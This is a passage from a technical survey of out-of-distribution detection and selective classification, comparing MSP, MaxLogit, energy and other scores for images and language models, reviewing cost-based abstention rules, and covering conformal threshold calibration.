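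More recent systems often add a large language model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the system keeps the classifier's answer when the classifier is confident. Otherwise it sends the request and the few most likely intents to a language model, which picks an intent or answers "out of scope". The language model learns to answer "out of scope" from known requests paired with lists that omit the correct intent, so its training needs no unfamiliar requests. But an unfamiliar request that the classifier labels confidently never reaches the language model, so the system still depends on the classifier's score.

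Other methods train a new detector. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines two text encoders with a small trained network. It reports improvements of 8–20% over recent methods in macro-F1 for out-of-scope requests. Macro-F1 balances missed detections against false alarms.

### Comparing pictures with text prompts

CLIP, a well-known vision-language model, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on 400 million captioned images brought the vectors of matching images and captions close together. To use CLIP as a classifier, users write a prompt for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog". The predicted class is the one whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

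The user can change CLIP's list of classes at any time, so "out-of-distribution" means only that an image matches no class on the current list. If the list contains dogs but no wolves, a photograph of a wolf is out-of-distribution, even though CLIP's training data probably includes many wolves.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) introduced maximum concept matching (MCM) in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. It is MSP with the cosine similarities sᵢ as logits:

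S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

MCM uses a temperature of T = 1, which would leave an ordinary classifier's logits unchanged. This is a high temperature for cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1 and usually differ by much less than 1. Suppose there are 100 classes, and a familiar image and an unfamiliar one both have a top similarity of 0.28. The familiar image has a similarity of 0.15 to every other prompt, and the unfamiliar image has a similarity of 0.19. Their MCM scores are 0.0114 and 0.0109, both barely above the minimum of 0.01. This is the high-temperature case from the analysis of ODIN, in which the top probability ranks images almost exactly by U₁, the average gap between the top logit and the others.

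Ming and colleagues tested the largest cosine similarity as a score, with and without softmax. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar ones, softmax lowered the mean FPR95 across four unfamiliar datasets from 69.1% to 42.7%. The gain probably comes from softmax removing the image's general level of similarity to all the prompts. Ming and colleagues attribute it to softmax magnifying the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, but magnifying the scores cannot change their ranking, so it cannot lower FPR95.

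Measurements in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* support this. CLIP's logits are cosine similarities multiplied by a constant, and their average outside the predicted class was 18.9 for texture photographs and 17.3 for ImageNet images. The textures matched all the prompts slightly better, which also raised their top similarity. Softmax reduced the FPR95 on textures from 86.6% to 57.8%, the second-largest improvement after iNaturalist. The overall level of the logits, which added little information in ordinary classifiers, can be misleading in CLIP.

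MCM works best with short lists of classes. Its mean FPR95 was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes and 32.6% with 100. It also reached an AUROC of 98.7% when the unfamiliar classes resembled the known ones, such as wolves and dogs, but that test had only ten known classes.

On the full list of ImageNet classes, MCM with a larger CLIP model reached an AUROC of 91.5%. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same model's image features, MSP reached only 85.7%, but the energy score reached 93.5%. MCM's main advantage is therefore that it needs only the class names.

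### LogitGap and its theorem

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes LogitGap as an improvement on MCM. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, the score is

S(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (z₁ − zⱼ), for j from 2 to K

This is exactly U₁, so MCM with cosines and a temperature of 1 already ranks images almost as LogitGap over all the classes does.

The paper nevertheless presents a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more unfamiliar images than MCM if T is greater than 2(K − 1). With 1,000 classes, T would have to exceed 1,998, but Ming and colleagues use T = 1 for MCM. At temperatures as high as the theorem requires, the two scores also rank images almost identically, so neither could have much advantage over the other.

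The theorem is also false as stated. One counterexample has three classes and T = 5, above the limit of 4. Every familiar image has logits (1, 0, 0), and every unfamiliar one has (1, 0.99, −1). LogitGap gives the familiar images a score of 1 and the unfamiliar ones 1.005, so any threshold that accepts the familiar images also accepts the unfamiliar ones. MCM gives them 0.379 and 0.375, so a threshold between those scores separates them perfectly.

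The error lies in the last step of the proof, which requires

T ≥ 2(K − 1) λ/(λ − 1/K)

where λ is MCM's threshold. The theorem drops the fraction, which is always greater than 1. At high temperatures λ is barely above 1/K, so the fraction is very large.

The experiments agree with the algebra. These are FPR95 figures for CLIP with ImageNet's classes:

| Unfamiliar images | MCM | LogitGap, nearly all classes | LogitGap, top 20% of classes |
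|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 79.7% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 75.9% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.4% |

The improvement comes from the paper's other idea, averaging only the gaps to the highest-ranked classes. The lowest logits belong to classes unrelated to the image, and their values overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images.

The simplest version of LogitGap keeps the top 20% of classes. Another sets the number using 100 familiar images and artificial unfamiliar ones, made by mixing the features of two images and adding noise. For ImageNet this gave 88 classes, close to the 90 to 110 that real unfamiliar images would have given. With this setting, the mean AUROC on the three datasets in the table was 79.4%, compared with 77.2% for MCM. The gain was smaller on far-OOD datasets, from 90.7% to 91.1%. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, LogitGap and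 MSP were practically equal, at 84.7% and 84.6%.

A test on sound recordings seems to contradict this account. Limiting MCM to the top five of 25 classes lowered its AUROC only from 94.9% to 94.7%, while LogitGap with the same five reached 96.2%. The paper concludes that LogitGap's advantage goes beyond selecting classes. But if the audio model's logits were larger than cosines, softmax would already have given the lowest ones almost no weight, so removing them would change little. In that case LogitGap would also gain from its implicit high temperature.

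### When the classes are pieces of words

At each step, a language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, uses the softmax probabilities to pick a token, and adds it to the text. Each step is therefore a classification over the vocabulary, with its own MSP, MaxLogit and energy score.

A low top probability may mean only that the model could phrase the same answer in several ways. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where a model may divide its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". If it gives each wording 0.5, the top probability is 0.5 even though all of its probability is on heads.

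A detector also has to combine the probabilities over a whole answer. Their product is the probability of that exact sequence, but it shrinks with every added token, so long answers look unlikely. Perplexity corrects for the length L:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of the t-th token, given the input and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.41. Perplexity is lowest, at 1, when the model is certain of every token, so a detector that treats it like MSP has to reverse its sign.

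Language models also have no list of known classes that defines what is unfamiliar. A news report about a new disease uses mostly the same tokens as any other report. Researchers usually treat text from another source or on another subject as unfamiliar, although image researchers might call some of these differences new conditions rather than new classes.

### Perplexity and unfamiliar documents

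In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues tested perplexity as a novelty score. They trained a model to summarise BBC news articles, gave it documents from other sources and measured the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. The table compares perplexity's AUROCs with those of a distance-based score.

| Unfamiliar documents | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
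|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 66.5% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| Forum conversations | 80.0% | 99.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It did even worse in translation, where its AUROC was below 50% on six of nine test sets, including medical texts and film subtitles.

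One reason may be that perplexity here is computed on the model's own output. A summariser generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its summary can have low perplexity even when the article is unlike any in its training data. For some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that may well have had low perplexity. By contrast, the likelihood that Gangal and colleagues used measures how probable the user's words are.

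The distance-based score averages the vectors from the model's last layer over the summary. It measures how far this average is from the averages for the training summaries, then subtracts the distance from those for summaries of general web text. It needs samples of both kinds of summary but adds little computation. It is also unreliable on some texts. In translation, its AUROC on legal texts was 35.5%, perhaps because those texts share much of their vocabulary with the training data.

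Ren and colleagues also tested how well perplexity and the distance predict the quality of a summary. They asked people to rate 400 summaries and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the distance. On chat dialogues, perplexity's correlation fell to 0.07. When they pooled all the sources, the distance had the higher correlation, at 0.39 compared with 0.30 for perplexity. Adding each summary's ranks on the two scores gave a correlation of 0.42.

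They then used these scores for selective generation, in which the system withholds the outputs with the worst scores. At almost every refusal rate, the remaining summaries were better with the combined score than with either score alone. Perplexity was therefore useful for judging summaries of familiar articles, even though it was poor at detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

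Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of different wordings because the answer is a single letter. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2024), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions. They recorded the probability and logit of the letter each model chose. The AUROCs below measure how well each separates correct answers from wrong ones. The study did not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, although Plaut and colleagues present it as a step towards detecting unfamiliar situations.

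| Model | Correct answers | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | – |

OpenAI's interface did not return logits, so GPT-4 Turbo has no MaxLogit result. MSP did better than MaxLogit on 10 of the other 12 models, so the level of the logits seems to have been mostly noise for this task.

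Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to have a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83 for MSP. But most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Even an overconfident model can benefit from abstaining if its wrong answers get lower probabilities than its correct ones. Plaut and colleagues had each model abstain when its answer's probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using 20 questions with known answers. They gave one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer. With abstention, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

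The scores worked worst on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with deliberately confusing pronouns, where MSP's AUROC averaged 57.9%. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on the other sets, but their mistakes were harder to detect.

### Energy and repeated mistakes

For free-form answers, semantic entropy handles differences in wording by comparing meanings. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, the method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that imply one another, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If four of five answers name Paris and one names Lyon, the entropy is 0.50. If all five name Paris, the entropy is zero, however the answers are worded.

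The entropy is also zero if a model gives the same wrong answer five times. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a Chinese factual test. When all its answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong about 44% of the time.

They propose using the logits to tell such cases apart. With the sign reversed so that higher means more reliable, the score for a group of answers is

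S = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

where n is the total number of sampled answers, i runs over the answers in the group, Lᵢ is the length of answer i, and zᵢₜ is the logit of its t-th token. Suppose every answer has an average logit of 20. If all five answers agree, the group scores 20, and if only three do, it scores 12. The score therefore combines agreement with the size of the logits.

Despite its name, semantic energy uses only the logit of the chosen token, which makes it closer to MaxLogit than to the energy score. Ma and colleagues tested how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones on two models. These are the AUROCs for semantic entropy, then semantic energy:

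| Model and questions | All questions | Questions where all answers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 71.6% → 76.1% | 50.0% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, English trivia | 69.6% → 74.8% | 50.0% → 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese questions | 77.4% → 80.2% | 50.0% → 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B, English trivia | 75.1% → 81.0% | 50.0% → 65.8% |

The gains in the last column average 13 points, but semantic entropy is zero for every question there, so it could score only 50%. Any measure with some information about correctness would have beaten it.

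The results also don't show that the level of the logits is what helps. The logit of a token is its log probability plus the energy score at that step, so for a single answer

average logit = average energy score − log(perplexity)

Ma and colleagues argue that probabilities lose information that logits keep, but the only existing method they compared theirs with was semantic entropy. Perplexity alone might have produced much of the improvement. Averaging the perplexity over the same groups of answers would have been a fairer test.

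They acknowledge that training does not force logits to behave like energies, and attribute any resemblance to the network's initial weights and regularisation. They blame the problem on the loss being unaffected by the scale of the logits, but scaling the logits does change the loss. The more likely cause is that, as in image classifiers, adding the same number to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged. In a language model, that number can differ at every token.

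## Do the scores detect novelty or likely error?

Most of the tests on language models measured whether a score could pick out wrong answers, while most of those on images measured whether it could pick out unfamiliar inputs. A system that can decline to answer has to do both, because it should accept only the inputs it will label correctly. An OOD detector, by contrast, should accept a familiar input even if the classifier mislabels it.

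Inputs A and C from the earlier examples show that the scores can lead to different decisions. A's top probability is 0.9995. C's top two logits are almost equal, and its top probability is 0.62. If C is familiar and its probabilities are accurate, its label has a 38% chance of being wrong. A threshold of 0.8 on MSP would accept A and decline C. But C scores at least as high as A on both MaxLogit and the energy score, so any threshold on either score that accepts A also accepts C.

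Li and colleagues criticise MSP for failing to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) points out that this does little harm if the classifier would have misclassified the ambiguous input, since the system should decline to classify either one.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the top class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so it is cheaper than abstaining when 1 − p is less than c. The system should therefore

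answer if maxᵢ pᵢ > 1 − c, and abstain otherwise

This is Chow's rule, named after Chi-Keung Chow. For each input, it picks the option with the lower expected cost, so no other rule can have a lower average cost if the probabilities are right. With c = 0.2, the system should answer A and decline C, because answering C has an expected cost of 0.38. With c = 0.4, it should answer both. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of abstaining varies from input to input.

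The probabilities don't have to be exact, but they must fall on the correct side of the rejection threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with c = 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. But if a classifier is right only 70% of the time when its top probability is 0.9, the system will answer inputs that it should decline.

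MSP is the network's estimate of the probability used in Chow's rule. This is a reason to use MSP for detecting misclassifications, but not for detecting OOD inputs. It is not a reason to use MaxLogit or the energy score for either task.

### Adding inputs that belong to no class

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. If an input has only a 50% chance of belonging to one of them, its predicted label has about a 50% chance of being right, whatever its top softmax probability is.

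Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They give a weight of c_in to declining a familiar input, c_out to answering an unfamiliar one, and 1 − c_in − c_out to answering a familiar one wrongly. The system should decline x if

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − maxᵢ pᵢ) + c_out p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

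Here p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The first term grows with the chance of a mistake on a familiar input, and the second with the evidence that the input is unfamiliar. The weights depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how serious each error is. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the first term disappears and the rule only does OOD detection.

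If c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.4, the system should decline A when A's density among unfamiliar inputs is more than about a quarter of its density among familiar ones. For an input with a top probability of 0.9, the cutoff is an eighth. The system should decline C at any ratio, because the first term alone is 0.19. The rule amounts to MSP with a threshold that changes from input to input.

A fixed threshold on MSP can fail badly, even if the classifier's probabilities are perfect. Suppose there are two known classes and one unknown class. One input has true probabilities of 0.45 for each known class and 0.10 for the unknown class, and another has 0.05 for each known class and 0.90 for the unknown class. A classifier that has learned only the known classes gives each known class 0.5 for both inputs, so MSP cannot separate them. Narasimhan and colleagues note that MaxLogit can also fail, because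 it also contains no information about the unfamiliar distribution.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) also found that the best rule is a linear combination of the chance of error and the density ratio. They proved that no method using familiar data alone can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Their own method also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

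### Better at novelty, worse at mistakes

Xia and Bouganis measured the trade-off on ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, which mislabelled 19% of the familiar test images. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly labelled images. The table shows the share of mislabelled familiar images and the share of unfamiliar images that passed each threshold. The figures for unfamiliar images are averages over nine datasets.

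| Score | Mislabelled familiar images accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy score | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| GradNorm | 87.9% | 44.4% |

The energy score accepted unfamiliar images at a rate 8 percentage points lower than MSP, but it accepted mistakes at a rate almost 18 points higher. It was also worse at detecting novelty when the new ImageNet classes resembled the known ones, with an AUROC of 82.0% against 85.6% for MSP.

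Some of the energy score's apparent advantage comes from how researchers usually test OOD detection. On the usual test, the energy score detected iNaturalist's species photographs better than MSP did. But when Xia and Bouganis compared those photographs only with familiar images that the model had classified correctly, the two AUROCs were practically equal, at 94.1% and 94.2%. The energy score had gained its advantage by giving misclassified familiar images higher scores, which improves the result on the usual test because every familiar image counts as one to accept.

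The better choice depends on which images the system receives and how heavily each kind of error is penalized. MSP did best when misclassified images from known classes accounted for most of the total penalty. As unfamiliar images became more common or errors on them were penalized more heavily, the energy score and ViM overtook MSP on images very different from the known classes, but never on images close to them.

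### Measuring all failures together

To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers plot selective risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how the score ranks the inputs.

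Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. They propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all inputs, including the declined ones. Suppose a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong:

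| Position of the wrong answer | Selective risk as coverage rises | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Third highest | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Second highest | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| Highest score | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.250 |

Each step up the ranking adds the same amount to AUGRC, but the last step adds three times as much to AURC as the first. For a large test set, if a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC is the probability that a correct answer scores above a wrong one,

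AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

AUGRC is the probability that, of two randomly chosen inputs, the first has a wrong answer and the higher score. With an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 90%, it is 0.036. A perfect ranking would reduce it to 0.02, and only a more accurate classifier could reduce it further.

When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores, switching the evaluation measure from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one case on CIFAR-10, AURC rated a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking above its rival because the rival had made a few very confident mistakes. Such mistakes were often on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

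### Do the newer scores beat MSP?

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested a range of scores on ordinary test images, known classes in new conditions, and new classes. None beat the simple softmax baselines across all three. On CIFAR-100, MSP had an AURC (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) of 70 on ordinary images and 289 on corrupted ones, compared with 88 and 312 for MaxLogit. MaxLogit did better when the new classes came from TinyImageNet, at 270 against 321, but slightly worse when they came from CIFAR-10.

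Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had put MSP at a disadvantage. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, so many confident answers tie. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%. MaxLogit doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use softmax.

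The 2022 study by Jaeger and colleagues tested only one newer logit-based score, MaxLogit. Its tests on new classes also left out mistakes on familiar classes, so they didn't count every kind of failure at once.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many more scores, by both AURC and AUGRC, on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They used statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best. Probability-based scores again led in misclassification detection on both networks, with MSP and GEN among the best. For new classes close to the known ones, the energy score and MaxLogit were among the best on the convolutional network. On the transformer, GradNorm and a score based on reconstructing the activations were consistently strong. This study also left mistakes on known classes out of the tests on new classes, so the energy score's advantage there can't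 come from accepting such mistakes. But its classifiers had at most 200 classes, and the training images were small.

On full ImageNet classifiers, MSP has a clearer lead at detecting mistakes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested known classes in new conditions, using corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and naturally difficult images. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

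| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| MaxLogit | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| GEN | 79.9% | 81.5% | 80.3% |
| Energy score | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| ReAct | 77.1% | 79.0% | 66.4% |
| ASH | 65.7% | 75.9% | 57.8% |

GEN did much worse than MSP here, although Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found both among the best scores. One possible reason is that they tuned the scores' settings for AUGRC on validation images. GEN's usual settings make it sensitive to the probabilities of unlikely classes, which may be a poor guide to whether the top answer is right.

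*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on familiar and unfamiliar images together and counts any answer to an unfamiliar image as an error, along with wrong answers to familiar ones. Its AURC figures, multiplied by 1,000, are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a transformer trained on ImageNet. The near-OOD and far-OOD figures aren't comparable because the share of unfamiliar images differs.

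| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| MaxLogit | 204 | 346 | 303 | 157 |
| Energy score | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| ODIN | 220 | 359 | 322 | 192 |
| ReAct | 214 | 336 | 291 | 132 |

The newer scores beat MSP only on the far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, MSP had the lowest AURC on near-OOD images, and only KL matching did better on far-OOD images, with an AURC of 93. Methods that edit activations often do badly on transformers, so a ResNet-50 might have given a closer result. Still, a higher AUROC for detecting new classes is poor evidence that a score will reduce the total number of wrong answers.

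### Combining two scores

Since the best rule has one term for mistakes and another for novelty, two scores may do better than one. Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC, starts from MSP and lowers the result when a second score suggests that the input is unfamiliar:

S(x) = −(1 − MSP)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

One option for S₂ is the negative of the length of the part of the activation vector outside the main directions of variation in familiar images. They set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. For a typical familiar image, the last factor is then about 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on MSP. For an image whose S₂ is six standard deviations below the average, the factor is about 21, so with an MSP of 0.99 it ranks level with a typical image whose MSP is only 0.80.

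In the ResNet-50 test described above, this version of SIRC reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%, while the share of mistakes accepted stayed at 52.1%. On the ImageNet transformer that Li, Sha and colleagues tested, its AURC was slightly worse than MSP's for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The best rule adds its two parts, but SIRC multiplies them, so an image with an MSP of exactly 1 gets the highest possible SIRC score however unusual its activations are.

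Narasimhan and colleagues added the two scores instead, using the second in place of the density ratio. On a CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the area under their version of the risk-coverage curve was 0.318 for MSP, 0.270 for SIRC and 0.204 for the sum. But with textures as the unfamiliar images, the areas were 0.350, 0.355 and 0.461, respectively. The sum follows the second score even when that score is misleading, whereas SIRC stays close to MSP.

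Shin and Kim combine MSP with the distance from an image's activations to those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They first remove the 512 main directions of variation from the activations, because MSP already contains most of the information there about likely mistakes. The combination did at least as well as MSP in 382 of 385 tests on known classes in new conditions, measured by a version of AURC that corrects for accuracy. But the gains were small, at less than one point of AUROC on each of the three networks in the table.

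Li, Sha and colleagues give each score its own threshold, so the system answers only if both scores pass. In most of their tests, the second score helped more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. For their main results, they used the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test images, so adding a second score could never make the results worse. They also ran a fairer test on a CIFAR-100 network, choosing thresholds for MSP and ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images and then testing on handwritten digits. F1, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of familiar images answered correctly, was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%.

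## Can an abstention threshold be set without seeing novel inputs?

Before deployment, engineers usually have many familiar inputs and few unfamiliar ones, so they set the threshold using only familiar inputs. They score familiar inputs that were not used in training, then set the threshold so that 95% of them pass.

Training inputs can't replace held-out inputs for setting the threshold. In 96 experimental settings covering images, text and documents, Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that thresholds meant to reject 10% of familiar inputs rejected 19.4% when he set them on training data and 10.0% when he set them on held-out test data. The false alarms nearly doubled because the features of the training and test inputs had different spreads.

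### Making the false-alarm rate exact

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns this recipe into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input x with n held-out familiar inputs, the calibration set, and compute

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with S(Xᵢ) ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1)

To limit false alarms to 5%, the system rejects x if u(x) is at most 0.05. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it rejects x if at most 49 of them score no higher than x.

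The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 50 with probability 50/1,001, just under 5%. This holds for any network and any shape of score distribution. It requires at least 19 calibration inputs, because with fewer the smallest possible u(x) is above 0.05.

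The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have drawn. A company has only one, and its false-alarm rate may be higher or lower. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the distribution of the realised rate as

Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l is the whole-number part of 0.05(n + 1)

| Calibration inputs | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation |
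|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95% | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5.00% | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 5.00% | 0.2 points |

About 95% of calibration sets with 1,000 inputs give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula by splitting 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets, and the observed rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version for users who need assurance about their own calibration set. With a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, it keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all limits at once. For a single limit of 5% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the user can get 90% assurance by setting the threshold at the 41st-lowest calibration score instead of the 50th-lowest. This reduces the average false-alarm rate to 4.1% but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

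Benchmark results have the same sampling error. Novello and colleagues calculated a "conformal AUROC", which accounts for this error by using a cautious estimate of the false-alarm rate. At a 99% confidence level, this lowered MSP's near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 from 87.7% to 86.6%, and the results for most other scores fell by a similar amount.

### The guarantee covers only familiar inputs

The conformal guarantee of rejecting 5% of familiar inputs holds for any score, even one that assigns each input a random number. But such a score would accept 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

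Real scores do better, but often not by much. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites OpenOOD benchmark results in which thresholds that accept 95% of familiar inputs also accept 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones. *AgriSense* (2026), a study of a virtual greenhouse, fixed a threshold at the 5th percentile of confidence on validation images of plants. One set-up, which used CLIP without further training, accepted 99.25% of the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 24.5%, so unfamiliar images usually scored higher than familiar ones. Checking only the false-alarm rate would not have revealed this problem.

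### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 9,900 familiar inputs raises 495 false alarms. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, ReAct had an FPR95 of 31.43% and MSP 66.95%, which gives the following results:

| | ReAct | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs caught, out of 100 | 69 | 33 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
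| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs among those answered | 0.33% | 0.71% |

Even with ReAct, the better detector, a reviewer checking flagged inputs would find about seven familiar ones for every unfamiliar one. If 10% of all inputs were unfamiliar, 60% of ReAct's alarms and 42% of MSP's would be correct.

A detector can still be useful when few of its alarms are correct. ReAct cuts the share of unfamiliar inputs among those the system answers from 1% to a third of that. Declining the 495 familiar inputs also prevents some errors, because the system would have mislabeled some of them. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as in Chow's rule, and the choice of 95% doesn't take that into account.

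Bates and colleagues show that a different procedure, which also needs no unfamiliar examples, can limit the share of false alarms among rejected inputs. It takes a batch of m inputs, sorts their conformal p-values u(x) from lowest to highest, and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most qk/m. It then rejects the k inputs with the lowest p-values. On average, at most a fraction q of the rejections are false alarms.

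This procedure may reject nothing. For the 10,000 inputs above, with q = 10% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. The system could reject inputs only if at least 100 of them scored below the entire calibration set. About ten familiar inputs would do so by chance, so about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones would have to as well. A larger calibration set would allow smaller p-values, but these would help only if the score separated the two groups very well.

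### Would more familiar data help?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They considered a collection of possible situations, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. They defined detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the collection includes every pair of distributions, except in the trivial case where the detector has only one rule to choose from.

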